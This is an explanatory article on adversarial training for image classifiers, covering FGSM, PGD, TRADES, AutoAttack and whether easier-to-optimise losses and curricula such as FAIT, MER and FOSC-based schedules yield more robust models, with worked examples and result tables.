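# Does making adversarial training easier to optimise make models more robust?

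## Adversarial training and what "difficulty" means in it

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models harder to fool. The model learns to give the right answer on inputs that an attacker has altered to make it fail. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers, where it is still the standard defence, and developers now also use versions of it on language models.

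The alterations can be very small. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel of a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, and GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier, put the picture in a different class. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. When they shifted pixels by a quarter of the brightness range, a simple classifier of handwritten digits got 99.9% of the altered test images wrong.

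Training on adversarial examples makes models more robust, but they still make far more mistakes under attack than on clean inputs. Some researchers attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation and expect an easier training problem to yield a more robust model. Whether they are right depends on which problem becomes easier and in what sense.

### The two nested problems

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

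min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The pair (x, y) is an input with its correct label, δ is the alteration, and S is the set of alterations the attacker can make. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E averages over the data. For images, S usually contains every δ that changes no pixel by more than ε, the perturbation budget.

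In the inner problem, the attacker searches the set of allowed alterations, S, for the one that raises the loss most. In the outer problem, the trainer searches for parameters that keep the loss low under that alteration. Parameters that brought this loss near zero would guarantee that, on typical inputs, no alteration in S could fool the model, whatever method the attacker used.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, attacks in one step:

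x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss changes as the pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses only the signs of these rates. It moves each pixel by the full ε, up if that raises the loss and down if it does not. The budget limits each pixel separately, so moving one pixel less would not let another move more. This reasoning holds if the loss is linear in x.

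Projected gradient descent (PGD) makes the same move in smaller steps. It starts from a random point within the budget and then, for a set number of rounds:

1. computes the gradient at the current point;
2. moves each pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its sign;
3. pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit.

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) write the last operation as clipping δ to [−ε, ε]. PGD-10 takes ten rounds. Because PGD computes a new gradient after each step, it can follow a curved loss surface.

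One step of adversarial training draws a batch of inputs, attacks each one using the current model's gradients, and adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered batch. The repeated attacks typically make adversarial training more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier, the worst-case perturbation can be computed directly, without a search. For example, a classifier with weights w = (2, −1) predicts +1 when the score w·x is positive. For the input x = (1, 0.5) with label y = +1, the margin, y times the score, is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is about 0.20.

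Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.2. Lowering the first coordinate by 0.2 reduces the margin by 0.4, and raising the second by 0.2 reduces it by another 0.2. The altered input is (0.8, 0.7), the margin is 0.9 and the loss is about 0.34. This is the worst case, because both coordinates have moved as far as allowed in the harmful direction. In general, the worst-case attack reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, here 3. Goodfellow and colleagues derive this formula for logistic regression and point out that FGSM is exact for that model. PGD with steps of 0.05, starting from x, would reach the same point on its fourth step and stay there.

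The attacker would need a larger budget to change the predicted class in this example. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a shift of 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁ per coordinate as enough to reverse the score exactly. Here that shift is 1, and any shift above 0.5 flips the prediction. With thousands of pixels instead of two coordinates, ‖w‖₁ can be large, and a tiny ε is then enough to flip the prediction.

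The exact answer also simplifies the outer problem, because the trainer can put the reduced margin straight into the loss and minimise log(1 + e^(−(y w·x − ε‖w‖₁))) without running an attack. The gradient of this expression with respect to w equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the altered input (0.8, 0.7). One gradient descent step of size 1 moves w to about (2.23, −0.80) and lowers the worst-case loss from 0.34 to 0.26.

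However, training may not converge even with an exact attack. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied a linear classifier when the trainer and attacker take turns, each playing the best response to the other. They proved that the two may never converge, although the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust.

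### Deep networks and Danskin's theorem

In a deep network, the gradient's signs can change within the perturbation budget, so the best corner to move to is no longer obvious, and the best point may not be a corner. Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave so linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation on networks built from linear pieces and found that an input and its FGSM version usually lie on different pieces, with more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. Mądry and colleagues take a middle position, that the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to land near PGD's answer when ε is small, but not when it is large.

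Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) note in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that mixed-integer programming can solve a closely related problem exactly, finding the smallest alteration that fools a network, but only for small networks of certain kinds. For other networks, researchers rely on PGD and hope that it comes close to the exact solution. Mądry and colleagues gathered the main evidence that it does. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were almost the same. Mądry and colleagues admit that a rare alteration with a much higher loss could still exist, though gradient methods would struggle to find it.

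If an attack did return the exact maximum, the trainer could use Danskin's theorem, a 1967 result in optimisation, to find the gradient of the worst-case loss. If the loss is continuously differentiable in θ, S is compact (closed and bounded, for ordinary sets of alterations) and a single alteration δ* attains the maximum, then this gradient equals the ordinary gradient at x + δ*. The best alteration may change with θ, but for a tiny change in θ this has no first-order effect on the loss. The trainer can therefore hold δ* fixed and take a normal training step, as in the linear example.

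Real training breaks these conditions. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, have kinks where no gradient exists. Mądry and colleagues regard the kinks as harmless because training almost never lands on one. A badly solved inner problem is more serious, as a short example from Liang and colleagues shows. The worst-case loss is the maximum of max(θx′, 0)² for x′ between −1 and 1, and training starts at θ = 1. The true maximum is at x′ = 1, where the gradient with respect to θ is 2. The point x′ = 0 is also stationary, so an attack can get stuck there. The gradient with respect to θ is then zero, and training stops although the model is as vulnerable as before.

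Even with a perfect attack, a training step can raise the worst-case loss when two alterations tie for the highest loss. For example, the gradients of the loss with respect to two parameters might be (1, 2) under the first alteration and (1, −2) under the second. A small step against (1, 2) lowers the loss under the first but raises it under the second, because 1×1 + 2×(−2) is negative. Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that a small step against the gradient at any loss-maximising alteration lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refuted the corollary with a counterexample that holds for every learning rate.

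To fix this, Latorre and colleagues combine the gradients of several adversarial examples. In the case above, the average of the two gradients is (1, 0), and a step against it lowers both losses. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the method raised robustness faster early in training and was more stable than PGD. But PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations. They say that current theory cannot explain why. The support for training on PGD examples therefore comes more from experiments than from the theorem.

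### TRADES and the measurement of robustness

Standard PGD training asks the model for the correct label on the altered input and ignores the clean one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the task. A classifier errs under attack either because it already gets the clean input wrong, or because the clean input, though correctly classified, lies within ε of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

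loss = CE(p(x), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

Here p(x) is the model's list of class probabilities. The cross-entropy CE is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much the probabilities differ between the clean input x and the altered input x′, and is zero when they are the same. This second term is the robustness loss, and λ sets its weight (Zhang and colleagues write this weight as 1/λ).

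The TRADES attacker maximises the KL term and does not use the label. It must start from a slightly shifted copy of x, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at x. When Zhang and colleagues raised the KL term's weight from 1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 44.7% to 50.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 87.0% to 81.7%.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack matters enormously. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with a budget of 8 out of 255 brightness levels:

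| Training | Clean images | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

FGSM produces a narrow set of alterations, and the network that trained on them learned to handle those and nothing else.

PGD can also overestimate a model's robustness, as *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows. Multiplying a network's raw outputs by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged, but the probability of the predicted class rounds to one and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. In one published CIFAR-10 model, almost every entry of the gradient had vanished, and dividing the outputs by a constant made the attack work again. Researchers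 call this gradient masking, meaning that a model looks robust only because the attack relies on misleading gradients.

To make such mistakes rarer, Croce and Hein put together AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by the user. It consists of four attacks:

- a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes and uses the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm with a loss that ignores the scale of the outputs, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
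- FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that crosses the decision boundary;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and so cannot fall for masked ones.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Robustness claims based on PGD alone therefore deserve some suspicion.

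### What authors mean by difficulty

Authors who call adversarial training difficult have different quantities in mind, and easing one of them can leave the others as they were.

One meaning of "difficulty" is how close the attack is to convergence, or how much more loss a longer or better search would find. A score called FOSC measures this. Liang and colleagues found that even AutoAttack, at its default settings, usually stops two of its component attacks before they reach their best values. Attacks used in training stop much earlier.

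Others, including Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022) in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, use "difficulty" to mean how high the robustness loss stays. They reason that adversarial and clean images follow quite different distributions, so it is hard to make a model give both the same output. But a low robustness loss does not necessarily mean that the model is robust. The loss measured under an attack is only a lower bound on the worst case, so it also falls when the attack gets weaker. And a network that gives every image the same output has a robustness loss of exactly zero. Mądry and colleagues saw something close to this in practice when very small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting one fixed class.

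Difficulty can also lie in the gradients that update the parameters. In *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022) tracked the average size of these gradients and their variance, or how much they differ between examples. Both were higher in adversarial training than in ordinary training. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 75, both fell sharply in ordinary training but rose in adversarial training. High variance slows the usual optimiser because an averaged step then suits only part of the batch.

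Finally, some authors look at single examples. A hard example is a training input whose loss stays high, relative to others, throughout training. Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, argue mathematically that adversarial training exponentially strengthens the influence of inputs on which the model is unsure and the gradient is large. A few such inputs can make the parameters swing back and forth. This account overlaps with the one about noisy gradients, but it suggests a different remedy, which is to change how much those inputs count.

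A weak attack is also different from one that is easy to compute. A weaker attack finds less of the loss available within the original perturbation budget, or uses a smaller budget, while an easier one takes less computation to reach its answer. The two often go together, as with FGSM on deep networks, but in the linear example FGSM takes the least computation and is also the strongest possible attack. More computation does not always make an attack stronger, either. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes, and it tended to level off at a lower loss than their self-adjusting version reached. Weakening the attack gives the model less to withstand, whereas computing the same attack more efficiently only saves computation.

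### The claim

In TRADES, raising λ should increase robustness and reduce accuracy, but Wu and colleagues observed that beyond λ = 9 robustness stopped improving while accuracy kept falling. They concluded that the robustness loss was too hard to optimise, and asked whether making it easier would make models more robust. They described reducing the difficulty of optimisation under PGD-10 as "a promising approach for enhancing the adversarial robustness".

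The PGD-10 condition matters because earlier methods made training easier by using weaker attacks or giving some examples less weight. Wu and colleagues keep the full ten-step attack and the weight of every example, and instead change the loss that the model minimises. Their claim is therefore narrower than "easier training is better", and evidence about weaker attacks does not settle it.

An optimiser works on the training set, and success there may not carry over to new data. The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on training data minus robust accuracy on new data. Robust overfitting occurs when robust accuracy falls on new data while still rising on training data. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, count robust overfitting among the failings of the min-max approach itself and propose a different game between trainer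 and attacker. If a model already overfits in this way, an easier training problem could just make it overfit sooner.

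## The case for an easier robustness loss

Wu and colleagues built their argument on TRADES, which remains popular alongside plain training on PGD examples, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025). For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues recommended giving the robustness loss a weight λ of 6, a setting that *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still follows. Wu and colleagues tried seven weights on ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, and measured accuracy on test images:

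| λ | Clean images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.6% | 46.9% |
| 6 | 81.5% | 48.0% |
| 9 | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| 12 | 77.9% | 48.2% |
| 15 | 76.6% | 48.4% |
| 18 | 75.7% | 47.7% |
| 21 | 75.0% | 47.6% |

Raising λ from 3 to 9 lowers clean accuracy by 4.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 1.6 points. Going from 9 to 21 lowers clean accuracy by another 4.4 points without improving robust accuracy. The robust accuracies at 9, 12 and 15 differ by about as much as repeated runs do, so robust accuracy is flat over that range before it dips.

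The table alone does not establish that optimisation causes the plateau, because it covers only test images, and a growing robust generalisation gap could produce the same result. Wu and colleagues base their argument for the optimisation explanation on an analysis of the loss.

### KL divergence as a Bregman divergence

To compare the losses of different training methods, Wu and colleagues write them all as Bregman divergences, a family of measures of difference that the mathematician Lev Bregman introduced in 1967. Each member of the family comes from a convex function ψ, whose graph curves upwards like a bowl:

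D(p, q) = ψ(p) − ψ(q) − ∇ψ(q) · (p − q)

*Bregman Voronoi Diagrams* (2007) gives a geometric picture of this formula. The divergence is the vertical distance at p between the curve and its tangent at q. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so the divergence is never negative.

If ψ is the sum of squares, D is the squared distance between p and q. The KL divergence, which TRADES uses, comes from the negative entropy, ψ(p) = Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have equal shares. The derivative of ψ with respect to qᵢ is ln qᵢ + 1. Substituting it, as *Information geometric bound on general chemical reaction networks* (2023) does in an appendix, gives

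D(p, q) = Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ − Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(ln qᵢ + 1) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)

The last sum is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one, and the rest is KL(p ‖ q).

With two classes, the probability p of the true class determines the whole prediction. The negative entropy is then p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), a U-shaped curve with height 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, and −0.693 at p = 0.5. Wu and colleagues describe each training point as sliding along this curve during adversarial training. The attack moves the prediction away from the correct end, p = 1, and training moves it back.

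Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.5 on the attacked one. The tangent to the curve at 0.5 is flat, at height −0.693. At 0.8, the curve has height −0.500, which is 0.193 above the tangent, so KL(0.8 ‖ 0.5) is 0.193. At p = 1, the curve is 0.693 above the same tangent, which equals the cross-entropy of the attacked prediction, −ln 0.5. Cross-entropy with a definite label is always the KL divergence from the label to the prediction, so the loss in plain PGD training is also a Bregman divergence.

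### Splitting a divergence lowers the total

Plain PGD training minimises one divergence, from the label to the attacked prediction. TRADES with λ = 1 minimises the sum of two divergences, one from the label to the clean prediction and one from the clean prediction to the attacked prediction. In the example, the PGD loss is 0.693 and the TRADES loss is 0.223 + 0.193 = 0.416.

With ordinary distances, a stop on the way could not shorten the route. But Bregman divergences need not obey the triangle inequality, as *Equivalence of Informations Characterizes Bregman Divergences* (2025) points out. They behave more like squared distances: one step of length 10 has a square of 100, while two steps of length 5 have squares that add up to 50. Lemma 1 of Wu and colleagues turns this into a rule. If q lies on the straight line between p and r, then

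D(p, q) + D(q, r) ≤ D(p, r)

The lemma follows from an identity for any three points, which the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) credits to Chen and Teboulle (1993):

D(p, r) − D(p, q) − D(q, r) = (p − q) · (∇ψ(q) − ∇ψ(r))

When q is on the line, p − q points in the same direction as q − r. The slope of a convex function never decreases along a fixed direction, so the right-hand side cannot be negative. For two classes, the slope of the negative entropy at p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.386 at 0.8 and 0 at 0.5. The reduction in the example is therefore (1 − 0.8) × 1.386 = 0.277, which is the difference between 0.693 and 0.416.

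Wu and colleagues conclude that TRADES is easier to optimise than plain PGD training because it splits the PGD loss. However, the inequality compares the two only at λ = 1. In the example, TRADES has the lower loss only when λ is below about 2.4. At the recommended λ of 6, its loss is 0.223 + 6 × 0.193 = 1.38, twice the unsplit loss.

The lemma is more useful when applied to the robustness loss alone, because λ then multiplies both sides of the comparison. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.8 on the clean image, 0.7 on a partly attacked image and 0.5 on the fully attacked image. The robustness loss is 0.193 when measured directly from 0.8 to 0.5. Splitting it at 0.7 gives losses of 0.026 and 0.082, which total only 0.108.

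The condition that q lies on the line matters once there are three or more classes. For example, an attack might change a clean prediction of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), shifting probability to the second class. If the partly attacked image gives (0.65, 0.1, 0.25), where the third class gains instead, the split total is 0.335, against 0.237 unsplit. *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026), a paper on pricing in finance, states the general rule in terms of angles: splitting lowers the total when the angle at the middle point is obtuse and raises it when the angle is acute. On a straight line the angle is 180 degrees. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and predictions need not move in a straight line during an attack, although Wu and colleagues found that the split loss was lower on average throughout training.

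A lower total does not by itself mean that optimisation is easier. In the two-class example, the loss falls to 0.067 with stops at 0.7 and 0.6, and to about 0.007 with stops at every hundredth, even though the model's predictions are still 0.8 and 0.5.

Splitting the loss changes its gradient. For two classes, the derivative of KL(p ‖ r) with respect to the log-odds of r is r − p. If the clean prediction is 0.8 and the attacked prediction is 0.5, the gradient has size 0.3 and training moves the attacked prediction towards 0.8. Adding a stop at a partly attacked prediction of 0.7 makes that the target instead and reduces the gradient to 0.2. The goal is still the same, because the split loss reaches zero only when the clean, partly attacked and fully attacked predictions all agree.

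### Why high entropy lowers the robustness loss

The shape of the curve also led Wu and colleagues to consider entropy. The negative entropy curve bends gently in the middle and sharply near the ends. Its second derivative, 1/(p(1 − p)), is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 21 at p = 0.95, so the same shift in probability produces a larger divergence when the model is confident.

Their two theorems compare models that have the same balance between accuracy and robustness, where one model's predictions have at least as much entropy as the other's. If the attack changes the decision on an input, the model with higher entropy has an equal or lower robustness loss on that input. If the decision stays the same, whether right or wrong, this conclusion also requires assuming that the attack shifts the probabilities by the same amount in both models.

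For an input where the decision changes, take one model that gives the true class 0.9 on the clean image and 0.2 on the attacked one. Its robustness loss is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.146

A second model gives 0.7 and 0.4. It makes the same decisions, right on the clean image and wrong on the attacked one, but its robustness loss is only

0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) = 0.184

When the attack doesn't change the model's decision, a drop in confidence from 0.95 to 0.75 gives a loss of 0.144, while an equal drop from 0.75 to 0.55 gives 0.086. If the drops differ, higher entropy doesn't guarantee a lower loss. A model that drops from 0.9 to 0.52 has higher entropy than one that drops from 0.95 to 0.94, but its loss is 0.337, compared with 0.001 for the other, even though both stay correct.

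The bend in the curve is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues also replaced the negative entropy with the sum of squares, which bends equally everywhere, and still reported a small gain in robustness. In this version, equal shifts give equal losses however confident the model is, so higher entropy can help only by making the shift itself smaller, as when 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.7 and 0.4.

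### From a lower loss to a more robust model

The theorems assume two equally robust models, so they do not show that high entropy makes a model more robust. The attack still succeeds in the example with the lower loss of 0.184.

The robustness loss can be lowered without any training. Halving the log-odds of the model that gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 changes those probabilities to 0.75 and 0.33, and the loss falls from 1.146 to 0.363. If the log-odds are halved for every input, none of the model's decisions change, so the same alterations still fool it.

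To connect an easier robustness loss to greater robustness, Wu and colleagues argue that training can give such a loss more weight, λ, before robustness stops improving. The best λ was 9 for TRADES, 12 with their splitting method, 21 with their entropy method and 30 with both. At these settings, their methods' robust accuracy was up to one point higher than the best TRADES result. The support for this step is experimental, and neither Lemma 1 nor the theorems imply it. The entropy method also needs the larger weight, since at λ = 9 and below it produced less robust models than TRADES did with the same λ.

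Part of the increase in λ only makes up for the smaller loss. In the example where the decision changes, the pull on the attacked prediction is 0.7 in the low-entropy model and 0.3 in the high-entropy one. A weight of 21 on the smaller pull gives 6.3, the same as a weight of 9 on the larger one. The probabilities are invented, so the match with the best settings in the experiments is a coincidence, but in general a weaker pull needs a larger λ to have the same effect. A usable λ of 21 therefore does not mean that training pushes the model more than twice as hard to resist attacks. For the argument to succeed, training with the new loss has to produce a model that resists more attacks without a corresponding loss of clean accuracy.

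### FAIT: a stop along the attack

The first of the two methods, friendly adversarial interpolation training (FAIT), applies Lemma 1 to the robustness loss. It needs a partly attacked image x\*, more adversarial than the clean image x but less so than the fully attacked image x′. PGD passes through such images anyway, so FAIT saves one of them on the way. For each batch of training images, the algorithm:

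1. adds a tiny amount of random noise to x;
2. runs ten PGD steps that increase KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)), as in TRADES;
3. saves a copy of the image after step I, as x\*;
4. computes the loss CE(p(x), y) + λ · [KL(p(x) ‖ p(x\*)) + KL(p(x\*) ‖ p(x′))];
5. adjusts the model's parameters to lower this loss.

Wu and colleagues allow each pixel to change by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 and move it by 2 levels per step. They chose I = 2, which worked best of the values from 1 to 9. At that point, the attack has moved a pixel by about 4 levels at most, half the allowed change.

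Saving x\* requires no additional attack steps, but the parameter update takes somewhat more compute because the loss involves three versions of each image instead of two.

FAIT relies on the attack usually making the prediction steadily worse. It does not check that the prediction on x\* lies on the line between the other two, or even that it is less wrong than the prediction on x′. When the prediction does not get steadily worse, the new loss can be higher than the TRADES loss, as in the three-class example, and it then also trains the model to correct the detour.

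### MER: a reward for uncertain predictions

The second method, maximum entropy regularisation (MER), leaves the robustness loss as it is and adds a reward for entropy. Combined with TRADES, the loss becomes

CE(p(x), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) − β₁ · H(p(x)) − β₂ · H(p(x′))

where H is the entropy and the weights β₁ and β₂ set the reward on clean and attacked images. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues reward only the clean predictions, with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.

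The entropy reward pushes predictions strongly away from certainty. Cross-entropy alone is lowest when the true class has a probability of 1. With the entropy reward at β₁ = 1, and ignoring the robustness loss, the best probability for the true class is about 0.78 with two classes and about 0.48 with ten. With ten classes, each wrong class gets about 0.06, so the true class is still clearly the most probable. Clean predictions therefore start closer to the middle of the curve, where a given shift under attack adds less to the loss.

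*Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2020) added an entropy reward to both plain PGD training and TRADES before Wu and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had investigated MER in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the reward raised the clean accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 from 86.5% to 87.9%, and its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack from 43.0% to 46.0%. Against an attacker with twice the budget used in training, the reward raised accuracy from 10.3% to 19.6%.

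Jin and colleagues explain the gain differently, by how fast the network's raw outputs change with the input. The entropy reward cut this sensitivity by more than a factor of ten, but dividing all outputs by a constant would also cut it without making the model harder to fool. They therefore divided the margin, the correct class's lead over the runner-up, by the sensitivity. Rescaling the outputs doesn't change this ratio, but the entropy reward raised it more than fourfold in PGD-trained models. This is better evidence of robustness than a lower robustness loss, because rescaling alone can lower the loss, as the two-class example shows.

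The advantage over TRADES was less certain. Jin and colleagues also designed attacks against the entropy-trained model, using softened labels. Under the strongest of these attacks, with perturbations limited to the size used in training, the PGD-trained model with the entropy reward had 45.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.21% for ordinary TRADES.

Wu and colleagues use Lemma 1 to argue that FAIT and MER should work well when combined. The TRADES robustness loss is an upper bound on the FAIT robustness loss, and MER lowers that bound. But lowering the bound doesn't necessarily lower the FAIT loss, so the case for combining them again depends on the experiments.

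### Why the ten-step attack stays

A weaker attack would lower the robustness loss with much less effort. Friendly adversarial training weakens the attack by stopping it early, but Wu and colleagues object that this discards the ten-step examples. They argue that attacks are harder to resist on new images than on training images, so a model that never trains against the full attack has little chance of withstanding it later.

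FAIT uses a weaker example in addition to the ten-step one. If a model gave the same prediction on x and x\* but a different one on x′, the second part of the split loss would still penalise it. The same model would have a robustness loss of zero under an attack that stopped at x\*.

The strong attack matters for MER for another reason, which Jin and colleagues found when they trained models with the entropy reward but no adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, such a model kept 37.5% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with small steps, but only 5.0% when the attack took 40 steps. Alterations computed on a different model, without access to this one's gradients, reduced its accuracy to 13.3%, well below the result of the ten-step attack on the model itself, so the apparent robustness was mostly gradient masking. They found no sign of masking in PGD-trained models with the same reward. For images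 that had survived the gradient attacks, 10,000 random alterations per image produced no errors.

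## The case for weaker attacks early in training

Wu and colleagues use the full ten-step attack throughout training. Other researchers think a new network learns little from examples that strong and should first train against attacks it can learn to resist. The idea comes from curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples before hard ones. Applying it requires a way to measure an attack's strength and a rule for increasing that strength.

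### FOSC

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed the first-order stationary condition (FOSC) as a measure of how well an attack has converged. Suppose the attack has moved the clean image x to x′, where the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is g. If the loss were linear, moving on to another image z would change it by (z − x′) · g. FOSC is the largest increase this predicts for any z within the perturbation budget:

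c(x′) = max over z of (z − x′) · g

The best z has every pixel at its limit in the direction of the gradient's sign, which gives a closed form:

c(x′) = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

The first term is the predicted increase from x to that best corner, and the second is the part of that increase the attack has already covered. FOSC is never negative, and lower values mean the attack has converged better. For the linear classifier in the first section, with ε = 0.2, FOSC is 0.109 at the clean input (1, 0.5), 0.069 halfway along the attack and zero at the worst case (0.8, 0.7).

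An FOSC of zero means that, to a first approximation, no allowed move would raise the loss. Either the gradient is zero, or every pixel with a nonzero gradient is already at its limit in the direction that raises the loss. This does not guarantee that the attack has found the highest loss. In the example from Liang and colleagues, where the attack gets stuck at x′ = 0, FOSC is zero although the attack has achieved nothing. FOSC also cannot exceed 2ε‖g‖₁, so anything that shrinks the gradient, including gradient masking, lowers it.

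On ordinary adversarially trained networks, FOSC tracked attack strength. When Wang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 test images with PGD-10, accuracy was lower on examples with lower FOSC. They also trained networks with different PGD step sizes. The most robust networks had trained on examples with FOSC closer to zero, although the losses on the training examples were almost the same in every run.

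### Dynamic adversarial training

FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Wang and colleagues suspected that the network was overfitting to strong examples early in training, though small gradients at that stage could also produce low scores. They tested their suspicion directly by using FGSM instead of PGD for the first 20 of 120 epochs, and the final network was more robust. PGD also converged better late in training, with over 35% of examples scoring below 0.1, compared with under 30% when PGD was used throughout.

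They then replaced the sudden switch with a gradual schedule. At epoch t, the attack on an image stops once its FOSC falls below

c_t = max(c_max · (1 − t/T′), 0)

On CIFAR-10, c_max is 0.5 and T′ is 100, so the threshold is 0.5 at the start, 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero for the last 20 epochs. For each batch, the algorithm:

1. starts each image at a random point within the budget;
2. takes a PGD step of size ε/4 on every image whose FOSC is still above c_t;
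3. repeats this until all images have stopped or had ten steps;
4. updates the network on the resulting images.

(The published pseudocode has the comparison with c_t reversed.)

Wang and colleagues compared this dynamic training with standard PGD training and with an earlier curriculum method. Besides PGD, they used the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which maximises a different loss:

| Network | Training | Clean images | 20-step PGD | C&W |
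|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | Standard | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| 8 layers | Curriculum | 72.4% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| 8 layers | Dynamic | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| WideResNet | Standard | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet | Curriculum | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| WideResNet | Dynamic | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

On the larger network, dynamic training gains 2.9 points under PGD but only 0.5 under C&W. AutoAttack did not exist yet, so C&W is the closest available independent check, and the smaller gain there suggests that much of the improvement is specific to PGD. The baseline was also weak. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reached 50.7% robust accuracy with plain seven-step PGD training by improving the learning-rate schedule, despite using a smaller network and a stronger test attack.

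Wang and colleagues also prove that their algorithm converges to a point where the gradient of the worst-case loss is small. The remaining error grows with the FOSC at which the attack stops, so the guarantee is stronger with accurate attacks and doesn't justify starting with weak ones. The proof also assumes that, within the budget, the loss is a strongly concave (dome-shaped) function of the image. This is false even for a linear classifier with logistic loss, which is convex. They conjecture that weak early attacks help because very hard examples early in training may stop the network from learning useful features or push it towards overly complex ones.

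### Curriculum adversarial training

The curriculum method in the table comes from *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018), which measures an attack's strength by its number of PGD steps. Training on CIFAR-10 starts with clean images and works up to seven steps. When accuracy on held-out images has not improved for ten epochs, the algorithm goes back to the best parameters so far and adds a step. Wang and colleagues object that the number of steps is an unreliable measure, because an attack can overshoot and end up with a weaker example.

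Cai and colleagues add two techniques. The first, batch mixing, addresses a problem they saw in training: networks lost robustness to attacks from earlier lessons. On photographs of house numbers, one network resisted six-step PGD almost perfectly after lesson 7 but had less than 10% accuracy against it two lessons later. Batch mixing therefore fills each batch with equal numbers of images attacked at each strength used so far. The second, quantisation, rounds each pixel to one of 16 values before the image enters the network.

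They counted an image as safe only if it survived every attack in a set that included C&W, PGD with up to 100 steps and attacks computed on other networks. The results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Curriculum | 41.1% | 62.8% |
| Curriculum and batch mixing | 2.9% | 65.9% |

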